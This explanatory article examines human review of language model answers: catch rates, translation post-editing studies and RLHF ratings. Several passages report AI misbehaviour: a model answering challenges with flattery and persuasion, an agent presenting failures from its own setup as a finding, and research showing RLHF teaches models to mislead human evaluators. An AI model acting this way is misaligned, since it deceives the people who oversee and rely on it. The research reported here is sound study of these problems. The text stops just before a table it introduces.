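# Human review of language model answers as a safeguard against factual error

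## What human review of model answers is and how it is measured

Human review of language model answers is a safeguard against factual error in which people correct, rate or approve a model's text before others rely on it. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Translators, physicians and lawyers now review model output as part of their work, and AI companies pay raters to do it. How safe it is to keep "a human in the loop" depends on how many errors the reviewer finds and how many correct statements the reviewer makes wrong. Whether review is worth doing also depends on how many hours it takes.

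### Why false statements read like true ones

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The model learns many facts this way, but it learns the form of sentences even more thoroughly. If a small museum appeared in the training text only once, or never, the model can still give a founding year for it, because a year usually comes next in sentences of that kind. The model learned its grammar and assured tone from millions of other sentences, so the sentence reads the same whether the year is right or wrong.

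Later rounds of training do not necessarily fix this. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the company Scaled Cognition, calls the models "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. He argues that developers tune them for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, and that tuning for anything other than truth makes them less truthful. That last claim is probably too strong, since a helpful answer is usually a true one. Even so, the polish of an answer is poor evidence that it is right, which makes a reviewer's job harder.

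One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first fetches relevant documents and the model then writes from them. Axios reports that this improves accuracy, but not to 100%. Reviewers also have to check for two different errors, because an answer can now misreport its source as well as be false. Suppose a company's annual report misprints its revenue as $40 million when the true figure was $44 million. A summary that gives $40 million is faithful to the report but false, and a reviewer who has only the report will mark a summary with the correct figure wrong.

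Faithfulness is usually the easier of the two to check, because the source is finite and the reviewer has it at hand. But checking it still takes more than reading the answer. In a Yale study that Axios describes, clinical notes drafted by programs called AI scribes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A note like that may contain no false sentences, so a reviewer who only checked each sentence in it would pass it.

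### The forms of review

In post-editing, a person corrects text that a machine has written. This is the usual form of human review before publication. For example, a translator corrects a machine translation, or a physician corrects a machine's draft reply to a patient, and the corrected text is then published or sent.

A rater reads a finished answer, or one sentence of it, and records a judgment such as "accurate" or "inaccurate" without changing the text. Developers use ratings to evaluate how often a model errs and to train it toward answers that raters approved. A rating protects the reader of that answer only if someone acts on it, for example by holding the answer back.

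In interactive appraisal, a person judges an answer using a tool that displays its claims, the evidence for them, doubts about them or a second opinion. Editors can use it before publication, and raters can use it in evaluations. The second opinion should not come from the model under review. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged mistakes in a model's output. The model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques, and used more of them the harder the consultants pushed.

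The effect of an error that a reviewer misses depends on where the review takes place. If the review is a check before publication, the error reaches readers. In an evaluation, the error makes the model look better than it is, and in training it pushes the model toward producing more text like it.

A reviewer can also find an error and then fail to correct it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) divide revision into detecting the passages that need it and correcting them using facts, and they regard both as hard. A post-editor has to do both, whereas a rater only has to detect errors. A post-editor who rightly distrusts a date may still replace it with another wrong one.

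### Catch rates, false alarms and the labels behind them

The usual unit for counting errors is the claim, a single statement that a person can check on its own. "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, the first in 1903" contains two claims. In FEVER, a widely used set of 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia, the verdict on each claim is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". The third label matters because a claim that nobody can confirm may still be true, so a reviewer who deletes every unconfirmed claim will delete some true ones.

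A reviewer's catch rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer notices, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct statements that the reviewer marks as wrong. If an answer has 100 claims, ten of them false, and a reviewer marks six of the false claims and six true ones as wrong, the catch rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is just under 7% (six of 90 true claims). The reviewer's accuracy, which is the share of all claims judged correctly, is 90% (six errors caught and 84 true claims left alone). Someone who approved all 100 claims without reading them would also score 90%, so accuracy alone is a very poor measure of a reviewer when errors are rare.

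Computer scientists call the catch rate "recall" and pair it with "precision", the share of marked claims that are wrong, here six out of twelve. They often combine the two into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high. When Iwamoto and colleagues asked language models to find the wrong words in newspaper text, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, reached an F1 score of 52%.

All of these figures depend on reference labels, the verdicts that researchers treat as correct when they score a reviewer or a program. One way to get these labels is to plant errors. Iwamoto and colleagues swapped names, dates, numbers and units in articles from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, so they knew where each error was, though an automatic swap occasionally leaves a sentence true. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The other way is to ask experts, but experts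 make mistakes too, and a reviewer who correctly disagrees with them is marked wrong.

Newspaper corrections are a source of natural errors that professional editors missed. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted 234 corrections that Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. They counted 121 wrong words, 79 wrong numbers, 30 errors spanning a whole phrase and four grammatical errors. The corrections cannot be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody recorded the errors that the editors fixed, but they do show how human errors differ from those of models. People typed characters with the right sound but the wrong meaning, left out zeros, or wrote "barrel" for "gallon". The researchers found only one such error in 620 false answers from two collections of model errors, so an editor who has learned to spot typing slips will find few in a model's draft. The models tended instead to name the wrong former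 prime minister, or to give a wrong number with the right number of digits.

Many studies ask several reviewers about the same claim and use their majority vote either as the review itself or as the reference label. Knowing how often the reviewers agree helps in interpreting that vote. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare unlabeled pieces of work from their own field. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts were judging overall quality, including style, and might well agree more on whether a date is right.

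Raw agreement overstates reviewers' consistency when errors are rare. Two raters who each mark 5% of claims at random will agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because neither marked the claim. Statisticians therefore often report a corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each marked 5% of claims and agreed on 95% of them, their kappa would be about 0.47, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

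### How many errors are left after review

A reader of the reviewed text cares about the errors still in it. Some are errors that the reviewer missed. Others are new, because a reviewer who raises a false alarm may "correct" a true statement into a false one. Let p be the share of claims that are wrong before review, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and fixes, f the false-alarm rate, and h the share of false alarms that turn a true claim false. The share of claims that are wrong after review is

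p(1 − d) + (1 − p)fh

The term on the left counts the errors that survive and the one on the right counts the errors that review creates. As an illustration, suppose the reviewer fixes a third of the errors, raises false alarms on 5% of true claims, and spoils one true claim for every ten false alarms. For 1,000 claims the result depends heavily on how good the draft was:

| Share wrong before review | Errors before | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors after |
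|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 33.3 | 4.8 | about 38 |
| 1% | 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | about 12 |

Review removes about a quarter of the errors in the weaker draft, but it makes the better draft less accurate. It adds as many errors as it removes when pd = (1 − p)fh, which with these inputs is close to p = 1.5%. Below that point, review adds more errors than it removes.

The inputs in this example are invented, and changing them shifts the break-even point considerably. Real values of d come only from tests with known errors, such as those on physicians who edit AI drafts of messages to patients. The least reliable input is h, because it depends on how the reviewer edits. A reviewer who changes a claim only after finding a source that contradicts it will have an h close to zero, so review can do little harm however good the draft is, but h may be far higher for a reviewer who edits from memory.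 The formula also weights all errors equally and leaves out omissions.

The effect of adding reviewers depends on how the editor combines their objections. Suppose three people with the same rates check each claim independently, and the editor acts only when at least two of them object. The catch rate then falls from 33% to about 26%, because two people seldom notice the same error when each notices only a third. The false alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.7%. In the better draft, ten errors become about eight instead of twelve. If the editor acts on any single objection instead, the catch rate rises to 70% and the false alarm rate to 14%. The 50 errors in the weaker draft then fall to about 28, but the ten in the better draft rise to about 17. At least with these inputs, a majority vote is the better rule for a good draft, while a bad one benefits more from acting on every objection. Real reviewers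 tend to miss the same difficult errors, so using three will usually help less than calculated here.

### What review costs

Where people check claims one by one, the natural unit of cost is a price per claim. For a whole piece of work the better question is whether a model's draft plus the review takes less time than doing the job by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues give a simple rule for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if the result is not good enough:

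expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the time the model takes, R the time for review, H the time to do the work by hand, and w the chance that the expert accepts the model's version. The same formula works for money. The researchers applied it to 220 tasks from their test, such as preparing a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts estimated that the work took them an average of 404 minutes by hand, or $361 at median wages, and colleagues in the same occupation checked the time estimates. Review took an average of 109 minutes, or $86, measured from the time graders spent on a task when they first saw it. For w, the researchers used the model's win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a grader preferred the model's work to a professional's.

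| Model | Win rate | Speed without review | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost saving, one try | Cost saving, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x | 0.90x | 0.53x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x | 1.13x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x | 1.18x | 1.63x |

A value of 1x means no change from an expert working alone. GPT-5 produced drafts 90 times as fast as the experts, but the gain fell to 12% after counting the time needed to review the drafts and redo the failures. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been faster working alone. "Repeated tries" means that the expert keeps asking for a new version until one is good enough. This increases speed with the better models but greatly reduces it with GPT-4o, because each failed version requires another review.

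On these averages, trying the model once saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 27% here. Even if every draft were acceptable, the expert would be less than four times as fast, because review would still take 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for doing the work without the model. Once drafts are good, experts can save more time only by reviewing faster or reviewing less, and reviewing less reduces the protection against error.

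The estimate errs in both directions. A win rate is a harsh test of acceptability, because a draft can lose to a professional's work and still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They judged about 29% to be bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. In the other direction, the calculation assumes that a reviewer always recognizes a bad draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. That is a large omission for a safeguard against factual error, since one wrong figure missed in a contract can cost more than all the hours saved.

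The models in that table are old, and the chance of acceptance has changed since. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A person would still have to reject or repair about five projects in six. The 27% threshold does not carry over to these projects, because their review times may be quite different.

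The research group Epoch AI has its staff grade models by hand on the group's own work, against the standard it sets for employees. In November 2026, none of six models met that standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's own index of model capabilities (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). An earlier round in October had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leaders then, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the graders' checklists. Hong, Burnham and Bye write in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that every one of the tasks would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a human had submitted it, and that someone must still find and fix each mistake.

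One of those mistakes shows that review can require more than looking up facts. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. The 22% figure was correct, so to catch the error a reviewer had to ask where it came from. By contrast, Fable 5.1 usually gets basic charts right on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

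Epoch's results also point to a gap in the GDPval rule, under which a rejected draft has no value. A draft that meets two thirds of the requirements may be well worth repairing. Post-editing saves time whenever model time, review time and correction time add up to less than H.

### The verification burden

The graders in the GDPval study were done once they had decided which piece of work was better, but someone who checks a model's answer for errors has no such end point. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls this problem "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), which the Kansas Press Association republished from The Conversation. People who write something generally know when it is done, but people who check it do not know when to stop, because they do not know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. If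 they find no errors after an hour, the text may have none, or they may have looked in the wrong places.

Feigh compares the task to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they come to expect nothing. If reviewers of text behave the same way, the catch rate falls as drafts improve, and the illustration with 1,000 claims overstated the benefit of review. Halving d from a third to a sixth raises the break-even from 1.5% of claims wrong to 2.9%. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. He adds that this makes them harder to describe, and it presumably makes them harder to look for too.

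After finding an error, the reviewer still has to correct it and check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix required, which lowers d even when the reviewer has noticed the error. Reviewers also lose motivation when an hour of checking produces no visible result, and people who work with a usually reliable machine gradually become less watchful. The engineer David Woods described the underlying problem in 1985 as a double bind, in which the machine in practice makes the decisions and the human stays responsible for them.

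How much time verification takes is less certain. Feigh cites a randomized trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. She also cites gains in office work, and says that such studies do not establish a universal verification "tax". The developers' mistake about their own speed is perhaps the more useful result here, because it means reviewers' impressions cannot replace measured times.

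According to a global study that Lockey and Gillespie (2025) describe in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This is the share of employees who have ever done so, not the share of answers that go unchecked. The catch rate for unchecked answers is zero, regardless of what the person could have found by looking. In a March 2026 paper on service workers that Axios cites, the main reason for skipping the check was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

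## Translators who correct machine translations

Translators were correcting machine-written text long before chatbots existed. In the early 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher at MIT, argued that computers would not translate well on their own and that a human "post-editor" should finish the work. In 1962 a project at Georgetown University had to post-edit its machine translations to make them usable. An advisory committee told the US government in 1966 that this had taken slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Post-editing took hold in organizations that translate large amounts of similar text, such as the Pan American Health Organization, which has used it since 1980. Muriel Vasconcellos, who led the work there, thought translators became comfortable with post-editing after about 100,000 words, as Mihalache and Varela Salinas note in *Meaning-Making Process and Error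 Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*.

### Light and full post-editing

The international standard for correcting machine translations, ISO 18587 (*Translation services*, 2017), defines full post-editing as work that yields a product comparable to a human translation, and light post-editing as work that yields a "merely comprehensible text". The choice depends on what the client needs. A manufacturer might pay for full post-editing of a manual, and for light post-editing of foreign-language complaints that its staff only have to understand.

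Light post-editing is supposed to correct false content. *The assistance role of LLMs and NMT in student translators' Chinese–English post-editing* (Shao and Zhu, 2025) describes it as tolerating clumsy grammar as long as the information is accurate, but ISO's short definition does not mention accuracy.

The ISO standard for full post-editing requires the editor to read the machine's output and judge whether it needs rewording. The editor consults the source text to understand and correct the output, then either reuses the machine's wording or translates afresh. The translation agency must tell the editor how useful the output is likely to be and mark which passages came from a machine and which from elsewhere, such as a store of earlier translations. Editors must be able to translate, write well in the target language and research unfamiliar subjects.

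The 2017 text of ISO 18587 predates chatbots based on large language models. In *ISO 18587*, Crossley expected a revision in October 2026, but the draft was still open for public comment until November 11. DIN's *Translation services* (2026), the German edition of that draft, replaces "machine translation" in the title with "non-human translation" and adds an annex that covers large language models.

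### Measuring the effort

Researchers usually follow Hans Krings, who in 2001 divided the effort of post-editing into time, mechanical work and thinking. Software records time in minutes and mechanical work in keystrokes. Researchers measure thinking by adding up the pauses, assuming that an editor who stops typing is thinking. Shao and Zhu counted pauses of at least one second.

Another common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professionals corrected a 14-word Italian machine translation of a question about why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps. The draft used the phrase "devono fare un salto in più" ("have to make one more jump"). One editor changed "salto" (jump) to "passaggio" (step), which is one substitution in 14 words,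 or an edit distance of 7%. Another replaced the whole phrase with "fanno i salti mortali", an idiom for going to great lengths. Replacing those six words with four takes four substitutions and two deletions, for an edit distance of 6/14, or 43%.

Edit distance measures how much an editor changed, but not whether the changes mattered. Correcting "1903" to "1911" counts as one substitution, even if it is the only change the reader needed. A distance of zero can mean that the draft was perfect or that nobody read it. The same ambiguity arises when researchers apply the measure to physicians' edits of AI-drafted messages.

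The other measures of effort are no better guides to quality. Shao and Zhu had 30 students post-edit Chinese–English translations with help from DeepL, a translation program, or one of two chatbots, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Total time, keystrokes and pauses did not differ significantly between the groups, but the students who used chatbots handed in translations with fewer errors.

### Marking the words that may be wrong

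When most of a draft is right, a program that marks the doubtful words might help the editor find the errors faster. Sarti and colleagues tested this with 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. Six edited the texts beforehand to supply one set of marks, and twelve judged the results. The remaining 24 did the editing that the study compared. They all worked on the same 51 documents, a mix of biomedical abstracts and social media posts that NLLB, an open translation model, had translated.

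Each language had four groups of editors, each with one fast, one average and one slow editor. The first group saw no marks. The second saw marks on words that at least two of the three earlier editors had changed, which is probably close to the best that marking can do. The third saw marks from XCOMET, a program trained on translation errors that people had annotated. The fourth saw marks where NLLB, the translation model, was uncertain. To find these words, the researchers ran NLLB ten times with random parts of the network switched off and chose the words whose probability varied most.

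No kind of mark made editors consistently faster. When the same people later edited without marks, the difference in speed depended on the type of text. With marks, two thirds of them had been slower on biomedical abstracts, some taking twice as long, but two thirds had been faster on social media posts, some three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suspect that marks in medical texts prompt editors to look up terms, while awkward phrases in posts are quick to fix.

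The marks did affect how much people edited, but in opposite directions in the two languages. In Italian, editors changed 12 to 16% of the text with marks and 5% without them. In Dutch, they changed 9 to 11% with marks and 14% without. The researchers suggest that culture plays a part. But only three people per language edited without marks, so the difference may reflect how those three people edit.

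Editors may change marked text because it contains a problem or only because it is marked. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared the marks with changes made by editors who had never seen them. The marks did tend to fall on real problems, though imprecisely. These editors also changed the marked text 1.8 to 6 times as often as the rest, depending on the language and the kind of mark, compared with about 1.2 times for randomly placed marks.

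The judges then counted errors in a sample of 148 passages. The table combines minor and major errors and shows the average for the three editors in each group. Accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, are the closest to factual errors.

| Version | Italian, all errors | Italian, accuracy | Dutch, all errors | Dutch, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 150 | 57 | 134 | 72 |
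| Edited without marks | 98 | 29 | 101 | 51 |
| Edited with marks from earlier editors | 44 | 18 | 120 | 63 |
| Edited with XCOMET marks | 99 | 46 | 134 | 59 |
| Edited with marks from NLLB's uncertainty | 119 | 52 | 84 | 53 |

Texts edited by unaided professionals had about half as many accuracy errors as the draft in Italian and about 70% as many in Dutch. The judges counted errors the editors added as well as those they missed, so these are net figures. The best marks were associated with far fewer errors in Italian but not in Dutch, where the XCOMET group ended with as many errors as the raw draft. With three editors per group, much of this variation is probably chance, and the table cannot show which kind of mark is best.

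The marks helped more clearly with serious errors. The researchers had planted 13 of these, for instance by negating a statement or changing a number, and editors with marks corrected 16 to 20% more of them than editors without. Most of the editors nevertheless said the marks had not helped them find errors they would have missed, and one called the marks "more of an eye distraction".

### Adding suggested corrections

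An editor who sees a mark still has to work out what is wrong. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), presented at that year's conference of the European Association for Machine Translation, reports on a tool that also proposes a correction. Eight English–Dutch professionals each edited eight texts of about 200 words, two in each of four conditions. In the first three conditions, they saw no marks, XCOMET marks, or marks wherever a language model's revision differed from the draft. In the fourth, they could also see the model's wording and insert it with a click.

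Editing improved the texts under all four conditions. An experienced translator scored the news texts 66 out of 100 as machine drafts and 84 after editing, and the biomedical texts 71 and 87. But neither the marks nor the suggestions produced a significant gain in speed or overall quality over plain post-editing.

The planted errors again gave a different result. Each text contained two critical errors, such as a missing negation or a serious mistranslation.

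| Condition | Critical errors fixed |
|---|---|
| No marks | 62.5% |
| XCOMET marks | 90.6% |
| Marks from the model's revision | 90.6% |
| Marks with suggested corrections | 84.4% |

The raw counts printed with these percentages do not match them. However, editors had 32 chances per condition to correct an error, and 20, 29, 29 and 27 corrections would produce exactly these percentages. If those counts are right, marks with and without suggestions differ by only two corrections. The difference between marks and no marks is nine, which is harder to attribute to chance.

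This is a best case for the marks, because the researchers marked by hand the errors that the tools missed. XCOMET had found only 11 of the 16 planted errors, and the language model only 10. With XCOMET's marks alone, the share of errors fixed would have risen to about 82%, if editors had fixed the errors it missed at the unaided rate. The share could be lower if marks lead people to read unmarked text less carefully.

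The editors also faced false alarms. They changed only about half of the marked passages and accepted 49% of the suggestions, though one editor accepted 27% and another 77%. Some of the rejected suggestions were harmless matters of taste. Six of the eight editors thought the suggestions made them faster, but the timings do not show this. Five thought the marks made no difference to the errors they found, but finding errors was the only thing the marks clearly improved. Tests of similar marks in chatbots' answers should therefore plant errors and count how many reviewers find.

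### What students miss and what they add

Two classroom studies from the same conference tracked individual errors through the editing, which distinguishes errors the students missed from errors they introduced. Mihalache and Varela Salinas had 20 Spanish-speaking students use ChatGPT to translate a 127-word German news item about inflation and then correct the result in a 45-minute class. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had 12 French-speaking master's students correct GPT-5's translation of a British newspaper editorial. Six students received a version made with a plain request to translate, and the other six received one made with a request for varied, natural French without phrasing copied from English.

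| Text | Errors in draft | Fixed | Not fixed | Added by students | Errors after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–Spanish, all students together | 67 | 37 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| English–French, plain draft, per student | 31 | 9.5 | 21.5 | about 5.8 | about 27.3 |
| English–French, idiomatic draft, per student | 24 | 3.8 | 20.2 | about 2.1 | about 22.3 |

The French figures are averages of two annotators' counts, and a partly corrected error is counted as not fixed. The number of added errors in those rows is estimated by subtracting the unfixed draft errors from everything the annotators marked as negative. In all three rows, the students removed only slightly more errors than they added. In the Spanish texts, they fixed more than half of ChatGPT's errors but added enough new ones that the total fell by only 13%.

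Students failed to fix 30 errors in the Spanish texts, leaving 23 unchanged and replacing seven with different errors. They were good at correcting surface errors, such as punctuation and number formats, but found tense much harder. They corrected three wrong tenses and left nine, because choosing the right Spanish past tense meant working out when the reported events had happened. They also had trouble with terminology, correcting ten wrong terms but keeping seven and introducing other wrong terms.

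The students also changed 65 passages that had been correct. The new wording was just as good in 37 cases and wrong in 28, so 43% of these needless edits did damage. This is a rare estimate of that rate, which is h in the formula for errors left after review. It is probably high for a professional, since these students read German at roughly lower-intermediate level and had little practice in post-editing. It also counts mistakes in tense and terminology that would not make a claim false.

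All these Spanish figures come from 12 of the 20 students. Mihalache and Varela Salinas recorded nothing for the other eight, not even a corrected machine error, and treat their texts as free of errors. That is hard to believe, because the other 12 drafts averaged between five and six machine errors each. Nobody interviewed the eight students to find out what they had done.

The French study offers evidence on whether reviewers miss more errors in fluent text. Students overlooked 49.2% of the errors in the plain draft and 70.8% of those in the idiomatic one. One passage mentioned a war that had horrified "European populations". The idiomatic version had only "opinions publiques", and three of the six students did not notice that "European" was missing. The idiomatic draft started with seven fewer errors than the plain one, but almost as many of its errors remained after editing. The edited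 texts based on it still had fewer errors in total, largely because students made fewer changes and so introduced fewer new errors.

With six students per draft, one careless group could account for part of the difference. Some errors in the idiomatic draft may also have been harder to spot for reasons other than fluency. However, Scourneau and De Faria Pires mention an earlier study in which students also left about half of a machine's errors uncorrected. Those students mostly polished the translation without consulting the source text unless someone made them read it first, and a reviewer who works that way can judge a translation only by its fluency.

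### Reviewing without a source text

Translators have everything they need on screen to check a translation, and they do not have to ask whether the original is true. Checking a model's summary against the document it summarizes is similar work. For most other answers, the reviewer has to find a source and decide whether to trust it, and sometimes no source exists.

Reviewers of model answers also tend to know less about the subject than translators do. The post-editor described by ISO could have written the translation, whereas people often ask a chatbot a question because they cannot answer it themselves. A physician who checks a draft reply to a patient is closer to the translator's position. The unaided Dutch professionals fixed five in eight critical errors, which is probably an optimistic benchmark for a reader with neither a source nor expertise. A factual reviewer does have one advantage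 in being able to leave style and grammar alone, since many of the errors that the students added came from stylistic and grammatical changes.

Two practices from translation should work well in factual review. Under an ISO rule, agencies mark machine-translated passages, and similar marking would help any editor who receives a document written partly by a model. Mihalache and Varela Salinas propose that students check meaning before style, give a short reason for every edit, and lose marks for rewriting without a reason. In factual review, the reason would be a source that contradicts the statement, and an editor who had no such source would query the statement instead of changing it.

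## Human ratings and edits as training data

An error that a rater misses can spread through training to many later answers, rather than staying in one text as a translator's missed error does.

### From a preference to a changed model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, the reward. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards. People could not rate every answer the language model writes during this step, so the reward model scores them instead.

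Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, define the difference between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. If the rewards are equal, the odds are even. If they differ by 1, a rater would choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. In the last step, the developer maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

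The distance is the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the model's choice of words has moved. Without a penalty on this distance, the model may settle on a few odd answers that happen to score well. A smaller β allows larger changes.

Suppose two answers differ in one date, and the answer with the wrong date reads better. A share d of raters notice the error and choose the correct answer. The others choose the wrong answer with probability s, so raters choose it in (1 − d)s of the comparisons. If d is a third and s is 90%, raters choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, and it gets the higher reward.

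Training then exaggerates that majority. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer and the model originally wrote the two answers equally often, the formula reaches its maximum when the model writes the wrong one 84% of the time for β = 0.25, or 98% for β = 0.1.

In one respect, missed errors matter less in training than in a check before publication. If raters catch more than half of a certain kind of error and raise no false alarms, most ratings will favor the correct answer, however well the wrong one reads. But if they catch fewer than half and the wrong answers are better written, collecting more ratings may not help, because the reward model only learns the same bias more precisely.

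### Answers that quote their sources

Raters can catch more errors if they are given the evidence along with the answer. For WebGPT, OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to search the web, open links and quote passages in a text-only browser. The model then wrote its answer from those passages.

Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge how trustworthy the sources were and how well they supported each claim, and then to choose the better answer. Raters did not have to research the facts themselves, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the 21,500 comparisons must have taken roughly 3,600 hours. Two raters agreed 73% of the time. The researchers used only the final choice for training, because adding some of the more detailed judgments did not make the reward model significantly more accurate.

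The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These figures measure preference, not accuracy. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. They also warned that their method rewards a model for picking sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

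DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, gave a short answer followed by one quotation. Software forced the quotation to match the web page word for word, so the model could not make one up. Raters judged two properties of each answer:

- An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation.
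- An answer is supported if the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

An answer can be plausible or supported without being both. When someone asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that said so. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it explains nothing. For another question, GopherCite gave an exact date for a rugby match in a poem. That answer was plausible but unsupported, because the lines it quoted contained no date.

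Three raters judged each answer, and the majority view counted. They found 80% of GopherCite's answers to 115 short factual questions both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of reference answers that people had taken from Wikipedia. For 121 questions that called for an explanation, the share was 67%. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model gave its answer a low score. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the shares among the remaining answers rose above 90% for the factual questions and 80% for the explanatory ones.

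However, an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true. Menick and colleagues point out that GopherCite would have had nothing to quote for a true answer, because few people publish pages saying that Red Bull doesn't give you wings. WebGPT's answers on TruthfulQA were truthful and informative 54% of the time, though the two teams scored answers slightly differently.

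### Raters find fewer errors in assertive answers

Raters often have no quotations to check an answer against. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how an answer's tone affects such raters. Five models wrote 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some under a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

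| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Nobody matched the two groups' verdicts answer by answer, so the share of errors that the crowdworkers caught is unknown. The researchers also based their figures on only about 60 answers per tone, and concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Even so, a gap of eleven to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

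Haste may explain part of it. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and their median pay was just over £13 an hour. This implies that they spent less than three minutes on each pair, compared with ten minutes for WebGPT's raters.

Factual errors also had little effect on overall ratings. In a separate experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors and another score overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it far less. Assertiveness and quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), so training on such scores may make a model more assertive without improving its accuracy.

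The models are from 2023, so their error rates are out of date. The 2026 translation study, in which students overlooked more errors in the more idiomatic draft, gives some support to the finding about people.

### Wrong answers that raters approve after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage too, but at about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) it was too long for most people to read in that time. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and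 could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

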